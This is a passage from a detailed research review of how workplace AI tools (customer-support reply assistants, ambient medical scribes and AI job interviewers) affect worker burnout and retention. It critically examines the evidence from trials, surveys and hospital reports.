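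The fall in attrition showed no trend by skill, which is a little more informative. Less skilled agents gained much more output, so attrition should have fallen most among them if higher output were the main reason agents stayed. Kinder treatment by customers fits this pattern better, because customers' tone improved more evenly across skill levels, with only the most skilled fifth of agents clearly gaining less. But a bias in which agents received the tool could also have lowered measured attrition at every skill level.

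Some agents may also have left because they disliked the tool. In the first month, agents with more than a year's experience followed 30% of its suggestions, compared with 37% for those with less than three months. Both groups followed more over time, and after five months the difference had disappeared. In 2023, Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote that sceptics might have changed their minds or left. They later found that individual agents also followed more suggestions over time, so departures can't fully explain the increase.

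Brynjolfsson and colleagues gave the retention result less prominence over time. They wrote in their 2023 abstract that the tool "improves employee retention". Their 2024 abstract included politer customers and fewer requests for a manager but not retention, although the attrition analysis was still in the paper. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in 2025.

### What happens after the first few months

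Even an accurate estimate would cover only the first months with the tool. Managers told Brynjolfsson and colleagues that agents had probably earned higher bonuses, because their targets depended on how quickly they finished chats and how many problems they solved. The managers also warned that the extra money might not last, since contact centres commonly raise targets when too many people hit them. This ratchet effect would probably show up too late for the study to detect. The researchers had no pay data, so they couldn't check whether bonuses rose.

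The company might also need fewer agents. The researchers roughly calculate that it could handle the same number of problems with 12% fewer hours of work. If it cut staff by not replacing people who left, those who stayed might hardly notice. Layoffs would raise attrition directly and could make the remaining agents look for safer jobs. But better service might lead more customers to ask for help, and the company could then need as many agents as before.

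### What other contact-centre studies measured

Three other studies tested AI in contact centres. Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues (2025), in *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, studied a European financial company that used AI to train its agents. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, ran a randomised experiment with suggested replies at Alibaba. The Tuck School of Business's *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* describes another Alibaba experiment, in which workers supervised an AI system that handled some chats itself. The main results of all three studies concern speed and service quality, and none estimates the effect on departures.

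| Study | What the AI did | Workers | Period | Effect on departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Suggested replies to agents | 5,172 | September 2019 to June 2021 | Fall in attrition, with quits and dismissals combined |
| Fouarge and colleagues | Analysed calls for trainers | 147 | February to December 2023 | Not reported |
| Ni and colleagues | Suggested diagnoses and solutions to agents | 5,940 | Four weeks of treatment | Not reported |
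| Tuck School of Business | Handled some chats under supervision | 647 | 17 days | Not reported |

The tool in the European study was closer to monitoring than to assistance. Agents had a training session of 30 to 60 minutes about every two weeks. Before the tool was introduced, the trainer chose three calls to discuss. Afterwards, software analysed all of an agent's calls and reported details such as hold times and how often the agent used filler words. Only the trainers could open these reports, and they decided what to show the agents. Agents had to attend the sessions, so they couldn't ignore the tool as they could a suggested reply.

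Fouarge and colleagues compared teams that started using the reports in May or July 2023 with agents who had not yet started or never did. Calls became about 60 seconds shorter, a fall of 9%. Agents with short tenure improved by 17% and those with long tenure by 7%. Because the agents only took incoming calls, they didn't handle more per day on average, though they did on busy days. Shorter calls left them more time for emails and paperwork. The company aimed for an average under 600 seconds per call both before and after the change, so it doesn't seem to have tightened the target as agents improved.

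Agents told interviewers that they liked the more detailed feedback. The three calls had often been unrepresentative, and trainers and agents had sometimes argued about them. So monitoring can be welcome when it replaces a judgement based on a few calls and leads to coaching. The study was too small to show whether the reports kept anyone in the job. The teams that used them had 84 agents, so cutting monthly attrition from 5% to 4% would have meant about four fewer departures over five months, too few to distinguish from chance.

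Alibaba's experiment with suggested replies involved 5,940 agents, enough to detect a big change. All had less than a year in the job and worked on Taobao, the company's shopping platform. Alibaba randomly gave 2,895 of them an assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Agents could send a suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it. About 18% of those with the assistant never used it.

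If monthly attrition among such agents were 10%, a trial of this size would usually detect a fall of just over two percentage points. It would easily have detected an effect as large as the one in the American company. Random assignment would also have ruled out the possibility that managers gave the tool to agents who were likely to stay. But Alibaba gave the assistant to everyone after four weeks, so any comparison could cover only departures in the first month.

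The results on performance are still relevant to who might leave. Ni and colleagues divided the agents into five equal groups by their pre-trial customer ratings. Access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points on a five-point scale in the lowest group and lowered them by 0.28 in the highest. With the assistant, the highest group's customers were also slightly more likely to come back with the same problem within three days.

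The likely reason is that agents handled several chats at once. When the best agents used the assistant, they took longer to reply in the later stages of a conversation. They also seem to have spent more time in other chats, though the evidence for this is weak. Ni and colleagues found no sign that these agents received more chats or worse suggestions than others.

Even an optional tool may hurt the people who use it. Taobao uses past performance to help decide which customers an agent gets, so a fall in her ratings could also change her later work. In a follow-up survey, agents in the highest performance rank liked the assistant less than those in the two lowest. An employer could therefore improve its average ratings while making the job less attractive to its best agents, but the experiment doesn't show whether any of them left.

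### When AI takes the easy cases

A tool that suggests replies doesn't change which customers an agent serves. At the American company, chats went to whichever agent was available, so everyone still got some easy ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the tool shortened chats by about 10% for the problems an agent had seen most often and by 15% for those seen least often. An assistant may therefore make a difficult mix of cases more bearable.

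A system that handles whole chats changes which problems reach human agents. On Taobao, customers had to speak to a chatbot before they could reach a person, so agents saw only the problems it had failed to resolve. Before the trial of suggested replies, 35% of customers who rated their chat with an agent gave it one or two stars out of five. Across the whole study, 38% of chats led to another contact about the same problem within three days. These figures show that the agents' work was often difficult, but not that the chatbot made it difficult. Many of the problems would have been hard to solve anyway, because company rules limited what agents could offer.

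The other Alibaba experiment came closer to testing this change. According to the Tuck School of Business, software sorted incoming chats into those that AI could handle and those that should go straight to a person. Fewer than 10% were suitable for AI. A worker monitored the AI's chats while handling others herself. If an algorithm flagged a chat as at high risk of going wrong, she took it over and finished it. She could also step in on her own judgement.

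So few chats went to the AI that the mix of the remaining work can't have changed much. If 40 of every 100 chats are easy and the AI takes ten of those, the share of hard chats left for workers rises only from 60% to 67%. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when AI handles most of the easy chats, and current models can handle far more than Alibaba's system did.

The more noticeable change for these workers may have been having to take over failing chats. An agent who does so has to work out what the customer wants and what the AI has already told them, and the customer may already be annoyed. In the experiment, which Zhu conducted with Yiwei Wang and other colleagues, average chat time fell and repeat contacts changed little, but customers gave much lower ratings to the chats that were suitable for AI. Shorter average chats may therefore come with more unpleasant interruptions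 for workers.

Some agents may prefer the work that remains. One manager told Brynjolfsson and colleagues that certain contact centres already asked skilled agents to review the AI's suggestions and write better ones. That work could suit an experienced agent who is tired of resetting passwords, especially if it pays more. A beginner who spends her shifts taking over failed chats has less to look forward to, and a 17-day trial is too short to show whether she would stay.

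## AI note-taking for doctors: does less burnout mean fewer departures?

An ambient AI scribe is software that listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's note. Scribes offer a cleaner test of the effect of stress relief than the customer-support tool does, because that tool may also have raised agents' bonuses and saved some from dismissal. Doctors who use scribes report less exhaustion, and two randomised trials suggest the same. Claims that these doctors also stay longer are based mostly on survey answers and one hospital's estimate of its own savings.

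### What the scribe takes over

*Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (Olson, Meeker and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical AI scribe. The doctor opens the appointment in the electronic health record, gets the patient's consent and records the conversation. A language model then turns the transcript into a note in the standard format. The doctor can highlight a passage in the note to see the matching part of the transcript or hear the recording. The doctor then corrects the draft and adds it to the patient's record.

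American doctors spend an average of 2.3 hours on documentation for every eight hours of patient care, according to research cited in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026). Many finish their notes at home in the evening, which the profession calls "pajama time".

An AI scribe usually gives the doctor no orders. It doesn't choose her next patient or score her work, and she can delete its draft and write her own. Managers at Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital group, still did some monitoring. One team reviewed how much clinicians used the scribe, and department heads had dashboards showing their staff's progress through training. An employer that kept the recordings could score them later, as with call transcripts, but the vendor in the study by Olson and colleagues erased them after a short grace period.

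### How good is the burnout evidence?

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports on a trial of 66 practitioners at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system. About three-quarters were doctors and the rest were nurse practitioners or physician assistants. The researchers randomly assigned them to start using an AI scribe in one of three waves over 24 weeks. The hospital and the US National Institutes of Health, not the vendor, paid for the trial.

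Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that a burnout score combining work exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.62). The share of practitioners with high exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%.

Professional fulfilment rose by only 0.14 points. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* gives a p-value of 0.04 for this increase, which would normally count as significant. But the trial had two main outcomes, and the researchers split the usual 5% allowance for false positives between them, so each needed a p-value of 0.025 or less. A small gain in fulfilment is therefore likely but unproven. Doctors who are less tired have one less reason to leave, though they may not enjoy medicine any more than before.

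A larger trial, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), randomly assigned 238 doctors in Los Angeles to use DAX Copilot, Nabla or no AI scribe for two months. Exhaustion fell by 0.32 points on a scale of 0 to 4 with DAX and by 0.23 with Nabla, although the Nabla result could be due to chance. DAX users felt less exhausted even though they didn't save a significant amount of time on notes, while Nabla users saved 9.5%.

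The relief may come from having to concentrate less. Practitioners interviewed by Afshar and Baumann's team described less mental strain and more attention for the patient. Alternatively, doctors who wanted the scribe to succeed may have given answers that favored it. Doctors know whether they have a scribe, and the Wisconsin trial admitted only people willing to use one.

The most striking figures come from studies with weaker designs. Olson and colleagues surveyed volunteers at six health systems before and after 30 days with an AI scribe, and the share reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. The study included 263 clinicians, but one site didn't ask about burnout, so the burnout figures cover only about 186 of them. The study had no comparison group. In addition, 179 of the 451 participants didn't complete both surveys, and anyone who disliked the scribe had less reason to fill in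 the second.

The way the survey was conducted may have made the improvement look larger than it was. Abridge, the vendor, sent out the survey at five of the six sites, and responses weren't anonymous. In the second survey, the questions began with the words "With Abridge", which encouraged respondents to think about the product's benefits. Abridge is also listed among the authors' affiliations, although the two researchers who analysed the data weren't paid by the company.

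Harvey, Morita and colleagues, in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (2026), found no significant change in burnout among 79 volunteers in Hawaii after three months, but their result is too imprecise to show that the scribe failed. Burnout fell 8.9 points, from 59.5% to 50.6%, which is not far from the 13-point fall that Olson and colleagues found. In their main test, Harvey and colleagues also analyzed the two surveys as if different people had answered them, which makes a real change harder to detect.

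Taken together, these studies suggest that a scribe would probably reduce exhaustion for doctors who want one, but a hospital can't count on a particular amount. The review *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* pooled the burnout results and calculated two prediction intervals, which show the range where the effect in a new setting would probably fall. Both intervals included the possibility of no effect.

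### A modest saving of time

Rotenstein and colleagues used computer logs, which are less prone to bias than survey answers. They followed 8,581 clinicians at five academic centres, 1,809 of whom received an AI scribe, and compared changes among clinicians with and without scribes over the same months. Scribes cut documentation time by 16 minutes, or about 10%, per eight hours of scheduled patient time. Total time in the record system fell by only 13 minutes, perhaps because clinicians spent some of the saved time checking notes or answering patients' messages.

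Work outside scheduled hours didn't change significantly. This matters for retention because a doctor who still works in the evening may not feel that her job has changed much. In the Wisconsin trial, after-hours work fell by half an hour a day, but the result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed the most extreme 3% of observations.

Some clinicians saved more time than the average. Those who used the scribe for at least half their visits saved 27 minutes of documentation, although the scribe may have suited their work best. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026) found that the vast majority of users thought they had saved time, but that doctors who had previously spent the longest on notes actually saved the most. If scribes do prevent departures, it would make sense to look for the effect among those doctors.

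### The Cleveland Clinic result

In August 2026, MedCity News ran the headline *Ambient Scribes Improve Clinician Retention, Cleveland Clinic Research Shows*. The research, *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* (Merlino, Blue and colleagues, 2026), is mainly an account of how to introduce a scribe quickly. In it, 60.0% of users agreed or strongly agreed that the tool had made them more likely to remain in practice, but Merlino and colleagues didn't count departures.

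This is a stated intention, and the study had no comparison group. Merlino and colleagues don't report how many people answered or the response rate. At least one author is affiliated with Ambience Healthcare, which sells the scribe, and the company's contract with the clinic included targets for how many clinicians it had to bring on board.

Keen adopters are less likely to skew the results here than in a small pilot, because 5,748 of the 6,130 eligible clinicians attended the training and 4,826 (79%) used the scribe at least once. However, the 60% leaves out clinicians who never tried it. Even if all 4,826 users had answered and 60% had agreed, those who agreed would make up only 47% of eligible clinicians. Enthusiasts may also have been more likely to respond, and the survey probably missed anyone who had already left the clinic.

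The question also doesn't measure how much more likely people are to stay. A doctor with no plans to leave can truthfully agree that the scribe makes her job more attractive. Suppose 5% of the 4,826 users, about 241 people, would normally leave each year, and the 60% who agreed would normally leave at the same rate as the rest. If the scribe makes those who agreed a tenth less likely to leave, about 14 fewer people leave each year. If it halves their chance of leaving, about 72 fewer leave, but the survey result would be the same.

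A doctor can also "remain in practice" without staying at Cleveland Clinic. Some may put off retirement because of the scribe and then take a job at another hospital that has one. Eric Boose, who co-wrote the paper, told MedCity News that doctors will probably come to expect scribes from any employer. If so, scribes might keep doctors in medicine without helping any single hospital retain staff, just as an assistant that every call centre has might not help any one centre retain its workers.

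Boose also said that several clinicians planned to delay retirement or continue working full time because of the scribe. This is plausible, since older doctors can often afford to retire, and an hour of typing in the evening may decide whether they do. But these are anecdotes, and nobody knows how many of those doctors would have retired without the scribe. At Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, 60% of respondents said they were more likely to extend their careers, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Ambient AI Catching on Fast*.

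It would be hard to get better evidence from Cleveland Clinic's own staff records because the rollout was so fast. Most clinicians became eligible in the same large wave, and the whole rollout took four months. If about 5% of doctors leave each year, fewer than 2% leave in four months, which gives researchers few departures to compare. A slower rollout would be more useful. *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) uses a staggered rollout of scribes in a large academic network to study adoption and productivity, and the same design would suit a study of departures.

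### John Muir Health's $3 million

John Muir Health, a Californian hospital group, looked at actual physician turnover and estimated that lower turnover had saved it $3 million since it adopted Ambience's scribe, according to *John Muir Health projects $3M savings with AI's help* in Becker's Hospital Review. Priti Patel, its chief medical information officer, said that turnover in 2024 was significantly lower than in earlier years, but that the hospital was still verifying the data. She said that many factors contributed, and doctors' comments suggested that the scribe was one of them.

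Ambience Healthcare's *John Muir Health sees an estimated $3M in savings* gives a more precise figure, a 44% reduction in turnover among primary care providers. The scribe would have needed a very large effect to produce this alone. If 60% of those providers used it and turnover among the rest didn't change, turnover among users would have had to fall by 73%. The hospital also limited access before January 2025 to full-time doctors who were keen to use the scribe regularly, and they were probably less likely to leave anyway.

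The number of doctors involved may be small. *Analysis of Electronic Health Record Use and Clinical Productivity* (Melnick, Fong and colleagues, 2021) cites research that found replacing a doctor can cost as much as $1 million. At that price, a $3 million saving would mean three fewer departures. A fall from seven departures to four would be a 43% reduction, but a hospital that averages seven a year would have four or fewer about one year in six by chance alone. At $500,000 each, the same saving would mean six fewer departures, which would be somewhat harder to attribute to chance.

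### Do doctors with more paperwork leave more often?

The usual argument for AI scribes is that paperwork burns doctors out and burnt-out doctors leave. Survey evidence supports both claims. In a national survey of 6,880 doctors that Melnick and colleagues cite, those dissatisfied with their record system had 57% higher odds of intending to leave their job within two years. Other surveys link burnout to plans to leave.

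Melnick and colleagues expected that doctors who spent more time on electronic records, especially on their inbox messages, would be more likely to leave. To test this against actual departures, they followed 314 doctors in a New England network of outpatient clinics from March 2018 to February 2020, before modern AI scribes. Thirty-two left, or about 5% a year.

Doctors who left had spent less time on the inbox than those who stayed, about 0.5 hours compared with 0.7 per eight hours of patient time. Less total time in the record system was also associated with leaving. Time spent writing notes, which a scribe reduces, had almost no association with departure after adjustment for other factors (odds ratio 0.99, where 1 means no association).

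Other differences between the doctors who left and those who stayed could explain this result, so it doesn't mean that paperwork keeps doctors in their jobs. The leavers had filled only 66% of their available appointments, compared with 78% among those who stayed, and doctors with fewer patients have fewer messages to answer. Because the network paid doctors partly for output, unfilled appointments could also have meant a disappointing income. Nine of the 32 leavers were 65 or older, and some may have been cutting back before retirement, even though Melnick and colleagues excluded each leaver's last three months. The researchers also suggest that doctors who are quick with the record system may find it easier to get another job.

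The staff lists didn't give reasons for leaving and the researchers didn't measure burnout, so their study can't show what would happen if software halved a given doctor's note-writing. But it does undermine the common assumption that if a hospital measures minutes saved, retention will improve accordingly. A more recent study of 432 hospital nurses, *Association Between Electronic Health Record–Based Nursing Workload and Turnover*, found that the 84 who left had spent almost exactly the same share of their shifts in the record system as those who stayed, about 34%.

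Record systems may also account for less burnout than their reputation suggests. Melnick and colleagues cite a survey of 1,310 clinicians in which workplace culture accounted for 17.6% of the variation in burnout and the record system for 1.3%. An AI scribe can't do much for a doctor whose burnout comes mainly from workplace culture.

Even if both steps of the argument hold, the effect on departures may be hard to detect. Suppose 8% of burnt-out doctors leave each year, compared with 4% of others, and burnout causes the whole difference. If a scribe lowers burnout from 51.9% to 38.8%, as in the study by Olson and colleagues, yearly attrition falls from 6.1% to 5.6%. That is a worthwhile reduction, about 25 fewer departures a year among 4,826 clinicians. But a trial would need roughly 31,000 doctors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it within a year, and the two randomised trials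 had 304 participants in total.

Counting only departures could also understate the benefit. An exhausted doctor may cut her hours instead of resigning, and Melnick and colleagues cite evidence that burnout is associated with working less. If using an AI scribe leads her to stay full time, the hospital keeps a day or two of her work each week, but its retention rate doesn't change.

### If more patients fill the saved time

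A hospital can easily use up the time a scribe saves if it adds appointments. A doctor with eight hours of appointments a day saves about 13 minutes, based on the average that Rotenstein and colleagues found. One extra half-hour appointment would take more than twice that, not counting any follow-up messages or test results, so she would finish later than she did without the scribe.

So far there is little sign of hospitals doing this. None of the five centres that Rotenstein and colleagues studied required extra appointments in return for a scribe, and Boose said the same of Cleveland Clinic. Clinicians with scribes at the five centres did see about half a patient more each week. They had averaged about 28 visits a week. If each visit lasted half an hour, the scribe would save them about 23 minutes a week, and the extra half-visit would take up 15 of those minutes. At Providence, a health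 system based in Washington state, researchers found no change in appointments per day, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Providence Continues to Measure Impact of Ambient AI on Its Clinicians*. One of the researchers said she had worried that the system might "punish providers for being more efficient".

These early results come from a period when hospitals were trying to win doctors over. The estimates by Rotenstein and colleagues are most reliable for the first five months after a clinician received a scribe. An employer may later schedule more appointments to recover the cost of the scribes, much as contact centres raise targets.

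Hospitals can also recover the cost of scribes by billing more for the same number of patients, since scribes can record more of what happened in a visit. UCSF, a Californian university hospital, reported 5.8% more billed work among doctors who adopted scribes. *Policy brief*, on scribes and medical coding, describes vendors shifting their marketing from saving doctors' time towards raising revenue. If the extra billing covers the cost of the scribe, managers have less need to fill the time doctors save, though they may also get used to the extra income and want more.

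Another saving comes from replacing human scribes. As UW Health expanded its AI scribe, the number of practitioners using a remote human scribe fell from 250 to 35, and costs fell by $4.4 million. The practitioners who switched already had help with their notes, so the software may have saved them little work. The human scribes may have lost work, but any job losses among them would not appear in a study of doctors' turnover.

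However, seeing more patients doesn't necessarily drive doctors away. Doctors paid by output may be glad to fill empty slots, and the New England doctors who left had more empty slots than their colleagues. A doctor who chooses to add a patient on a quiet afternoon earns more and can stop when she is tired. If the hospital adds the same patient to a full clinic, she loses the break that the scribe had made possible.

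## AI in hiring: keeping more workers by choosing different ones

Reply assistants and AI scribes change the jobs of existing workers, but an employer can also raise retention by changing whom it hires. Suppose half of a call centre's new hires have a 3% chance of quitting each month and the other half have a 15% chance. If nobody is dismissed, 42% of all the new hires remain after a year. That rises to 53% if a hiring tool raises the first group's share of hires to 70%, even though the work and pay are the same. The people the firm turned away will probably take jobs elsewhere and quit those, so turnover across the industry may not fall.

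In a large experiment, an AI interviewer raised one-month retention by 17%, measured as a share of everyone who applied. The increase came from more applicants starting work, so it isn't evidence that choosing different workers made those hired more likely to stay.

### An AI interviewer in the Philippines

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that hires customer-service staff in the Philippines for American and European companies. The jobs were entry-level and paid about $280 to $435 a month. Between March and June 2025, the firm received 70,884 applications and randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to three groups. An AI voice agent interviewed one group by phone, human recruiters interviewed another, and the third could choose between them. Of those who made a choice, 78% picked the AI.

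The AI agent told applicants at the start that it was an AI. It followed the same interview guide as the human recruiters, which covered up to 14 topics, and could ask follow-up questions. Applicants then took a language and analytical test. Human recruiters made every hiring decision using the interview and test results, and part of their task was to judge whether the applicant would leave soon.

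The table compares the two groups that had no choice of interviewer. The last two rows are calculated from the same counts but leave out people who dropped out earlier.

| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible applicants | 13,557 | 40,103 | |
| Received an offer | 1,179 (8.7%) | 3,904 (9.7%) | +12% |
| Started the job | 763 (5.6%) | 2,653 (6.6%) | +18% |
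| Still employed a month after starting | 626 (4.6%) | 2,172 (5.4%) | +17% |
| Still employed, as a share of accepted offers | 56.5% | 60.1% | +6% |
| Still employed, as a share of starters | 82.0% | 81.9% | None |

### Retention per applicant and per starter

The 17% increase is in retention per applicant, which counts everyone who applied, including the more than 90% who never got an offer. Most employers mean retention per starter, the share of people who began the job and are still in it. To get from one to the other, divide the change in retention per applicant by the change in starts:

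1.17 / 1.18 ≈ 0.99

The counts give an even closer match. A month after starting, 626 of 763 people remained in the human group and 2,172 of 2,653 in the AI group, or 82% of each. For every 10,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to about 99 more people starting work, of whom 80 were still there a month later and 19 had left. The number of early departures therefore rose slightly, because more people had started.

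These denominators are easy to mix up. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, from Jabarian's own university, applies the 6% gain to people who had started the job, but the figure is for people who had accepted an offer. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter item *Chatbot Interviewers Fill More Jobs* describes the result as "fewer quick departures", which also suggests people who had started. When Jabarian and Henkel asked the recruiters to predict the results, 48% expected the AI interviews to lower retention and 39% expected no difference. The 39% were right if they were thinking of people who had started the job.

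The match may not be exact. The human group had only 763 starters, so the true difference could be about three percentage points in either direction. The firm also randomised applicants, not starters, so the people who started in one group may differ from those who started in the other.

Measured retention also depends on what counts as a start. Applicants counted as starters only after they passed the client's checks and completed training, and many who accepted an offer never turned up for training or missed part of it. In the AI group, 73% of those who accepted an offer went on to start, compared with 69% in the human group. Some of that gain may come from fewer people giving up during training. An employer who puts trainees on the payroll from their first day would record this as better retention rather than more starts.

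### Four months later

Later versions of the study follow workers for longer. Tinbergen Institute's *AI Automation of Job Interviews* (2025), the abstract for an October seminar, reports that retention per applicant was 16–18% higher with AI interviews at dates up to four months. Because 18% more applicants started work, retention among those who started was still within about 2% of the human group's.

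Retention was also low in both groups, so AI interviews did not find many people willing to stay in a call centre. In *Can an AI Interview You Better Than a Human?*, a podcast on the study, Benzell and Fradkin put the share of applicants in the human group who still had the job after 120 days at about 2%, or roughly a third of those who had started.

In the 2026 version, one-month retention rose by 18%, as did starts, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of AI recruitment systems (Zhao and Wei, 2026). Jabarian and Henkel also added performance data to this version and found no decline in the productivity of the people hired. Zhao and Wei point out that only some of the hires had performance records, and that the three measures covered different sets of workers. A modest difference in productivity could therefore have gone unnoticed.

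Unlike the records in the American customer-support study, the Philippine data separate quits from dismissals. In both groups, about 59% of people who left after starting had quit, mostly to take another job, return to education or care for family. Employers dismissed the rest, mainly for absence or failed performance checks. If the split was the same in the first month, about 11 of every 100 starters quit and 7 were dismissed, whoever had interviewed them. Some of those dismissed for absence had probably decided to leave and stopped turning up, so the true share of quits may be higher.

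Benzell suggested on the podcast that people hired through AI interviews stayed longer because they were slightly less likely to quit. The August 2025 counts don't support this, since neither the share of starters who stayed nor the split between quits and dismissals changed. Fradkin was more cautious, and thought the two methods mostly hired the same people and that the study had little power to detect differences in dismissals.

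### Why did more people start?

About two-thirds of the increase in starts came from extra offers, and the rest from a larger share of offers leading to a start. Recruiters may have made more offers because they had better information. The AI covered a median of nine topics per interview, compared with five for human recruiters, who more often cut an interview short because the applicant didn't meet a requirement. In human-led interviews, applicants were more likely to get an offer when more topics were covered, though this link was no longer significant after adjustment for test scores and other factors.

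The recruiters may also have scored the AI-led interviews more leniently. They had conducted the human-led interviews themselves, but they judged the AI-led ones from a recording and transcript. They gave the AI-led interviews higher scores, and the difference came entirely from more middling scores and fewer low ones.

If recruiters had only lowered their standards, the extra hires should have been worse. If we assume that everyone who would have started after a human interview would also have started after an AI one, about 81% of the extra starters stayed for a month, almost the same rate as for everyone else. This suggests that the human interviews had been turning away people who were just as likely to stay that long. But if the AI interviews led recruiters to choose substantially different people, we can't work out the extra starters' retention rate from the counts.

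Faster interviews are another possible explanation. The AI could interview people as soon as they were invited, while a human recruiter had to find a free slot, and applicants in this market often apply to several recruitment firms at once. Fradkin suggested that someone who has just applied may be keener and better prepared than the same person a week later. Offers took longer in the AI group because a recruiter still had to review the interview, so the overall process was no faster. A human interviewer available at any hour might have achieved some of the same gain.

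The usefulness of the gain depends on how many people the employer wants to hire. PSG's clients had a steady demand for workers, so recruiters could make an offer to anyone they judged good enough. A firm with 100 vacancies can't hire 118 people, but it could fill its vacancies from fewer applicants. At the start rates in the experiment, it would need about 1,510 applicants with AI interviews instead of 1,780 with human ones. About 82 of the 100 starters would remain after a month in either case, so the firm would save on recruitment but have the same turnover.

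PSG supplied the data but had no role in the analysis, according to Jabarian and Henkel, who registered their plan in advance. After the study ended, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory position at the firm.

### A test that picked people who stayed

A study that predates AI interviewers provides better evidence of a hiring tool selecting people who stay. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examined a job test that 15 firms employing low-skilled service workers introduced at different dates across 131 locations. The test gave hiring managers a recommendation on each applicant, which they could overrule.

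Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer. This result is per hire, so hiring more people can't explain it by itself. For example, if workers left at a steady 10% a month, their average stay would be ten months. Raising that average by 15%, to 11.5 months, would lower the monthly leaving rate to 8.7% and raise twelve-month retention from 28% to 34%.

Hoffman and colleagues also asked whether managers chose better than the test when they overruled it. A manager might have learned in conversation that a low-scoring applicant lived near the workplace and badly wanted the job. If managers mostly used such knowledge well, those who overruled the test more often should have hired people who stayed at least as long as other managers' hires. But among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who overruled the test more often hired people who left sooner. Hoffman and colleagues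 concluded that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken.

A manager might accept shorter stays in return for better workers. Hoffman and colleagues checked this at the firms that recorded output per hour and considered it unlikely to explain the result. A harder problem is that nobody randomly assigned managers to make exceptions. At an unpleasant workplace, the best applicants may turn down the job, so the manager has to hire people with lower scores, who may then leave quickly because the workplace is unpleasant. The study compared managers with similar applicant pools, but similar applicants can still differ in how willing they are to work at a particular workplace.

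Some of the gain in tenure may have come from fewer dismissals rather than fewer quits. ERE's *Tests Are Better at Hiring Than You*, in the recruitment trade press, reported that people hired on grounds other than their test results were more likely to quit or be fired.

The job test recommended whom to hire and worked best where managers followed its recommendations, while the AI interviewer only gathered information for a recruiter to judge. The recruiters in the Philippines put less weight on the interview and more on the language test when the AI did the interview, but good English doesn't show that someone will stay, and it may help them get a better job.

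The case for selecting people who will stay therefore depends on the older test. The AI interviewer may have found suitable people whom human interviewers missed, but those people were about as likely to leave as anyone else.

### When several tools arrive together

If a firm buys hiring software, an AI assistant and call-scoring software in the same year, hiring different workers can hide serious harm in its overall retention rate. Suppose the call centre with equal numbers of settlers and movers introduces a hiring test that raises the settlers' share of new hires to 70%. It also starts scoring calls, which adds two percentage points to everyone's monthly quit hazard. After a year, 41% of the new intake remain, compared with 42% before. Management could reasonably conclude that nothing had changed, although everyone had become more likely to quit.

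The problem would show up among staff hired before the test was introduced, because the test can't have influenced which of them were hired. If they quit more often than earlier workers did after the same time in the job, and the local job market hasn't changed, call scoring is a likely cause. The firm should therefore group its workers by when they were hired and which tools they use.

Successful recruitment can also make retention look worse. In the earlier example of a firm with 90 settled workers and ten recent hires, the average monthly hazard was 2.1%. If better interviews bring in 12 recent hires instead of ten, the average rises to 2.3%, even though neither group has become more likely to quit.

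Applicants also select themselves, because some drop out when they are asked to do an AI interview. Around 63% of American job-seekers have had one, according to figures from the hiring-software company Greenhouse (Fortune, 2026). In Jabarian and Henkel's study in the Philippines, applicants ended about 5% of the AI interviews because they didn't want to talk to an AI. Jabarian and Henkel still counted those people in the AI group, so their results per applicant include these dropouts. An employer that looks only at its staff lists will miss them, and if people who dislike AI interviews also dislike AI at work, its recruits will seem unusually content with its other AI tools.

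A firm could measure how an AI assistant affects quitting by hiring people first and then randomly choosing which of them get the assistant. The hiring software would have affected both groups equally, so the firm's choice of whom to hire could not explain a later difference in quitting between them.

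## Does being monitored make people quit? Experiments in firms

*Money or Monitoring* (Cai, Luo and Wang, 2025) reports a randomized experiment at a Chinese electric car maker. An extra monitoring visit each week improved workers' performance ratings but made them 12.5 percentage points less likely to be at the firm at the end of the year. This is direct evidence that monitoring can cause workers to leave, though the monitors were people with paper forms, and workers may react differently to software.

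### One extra visit a week

The company had about 1,000 workers, and roughly a quarter of its new hires left within ten days. People on the production line worked in groups called stations, which averaged 2.7 workers. Managers, engineers and monitoring staff together visited a typical station about 17 times a week, usually for around five minutes, so workers were used to visitors. The company could fine workers up to 260 RMB for poor work and pay them a bonus for good work.

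Cai and colleagues took 79 stations that had at least one recent hire and randomly chose 33 of them for extra monitoring. Once a week for six weeks, a member of the monitoring staff was supposed to make an additional visit of about eight minutes. During the visit, the monitor filled in a form in front of the workers, rating each of them, new or experienced, on production, safety, quality, attitude and overall performance.

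In a separate trial, the firm offered 100 of 328 successful applicants a signing bonus of 1,600 RMB, almost half a month's pay, to be paid after one month. At that point, 100 of the new hires who had been offered no bonus were still there, and the firm gave 44 of them a surprise bonus of the same size. Because the firm randomised bonuses and monitoring separately, a new hire could get both, one or neither.

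The table shows the estimated effects, with standard errors in brackets. A standard error measures how far chance typically moves an estimate. An effect at least twice its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

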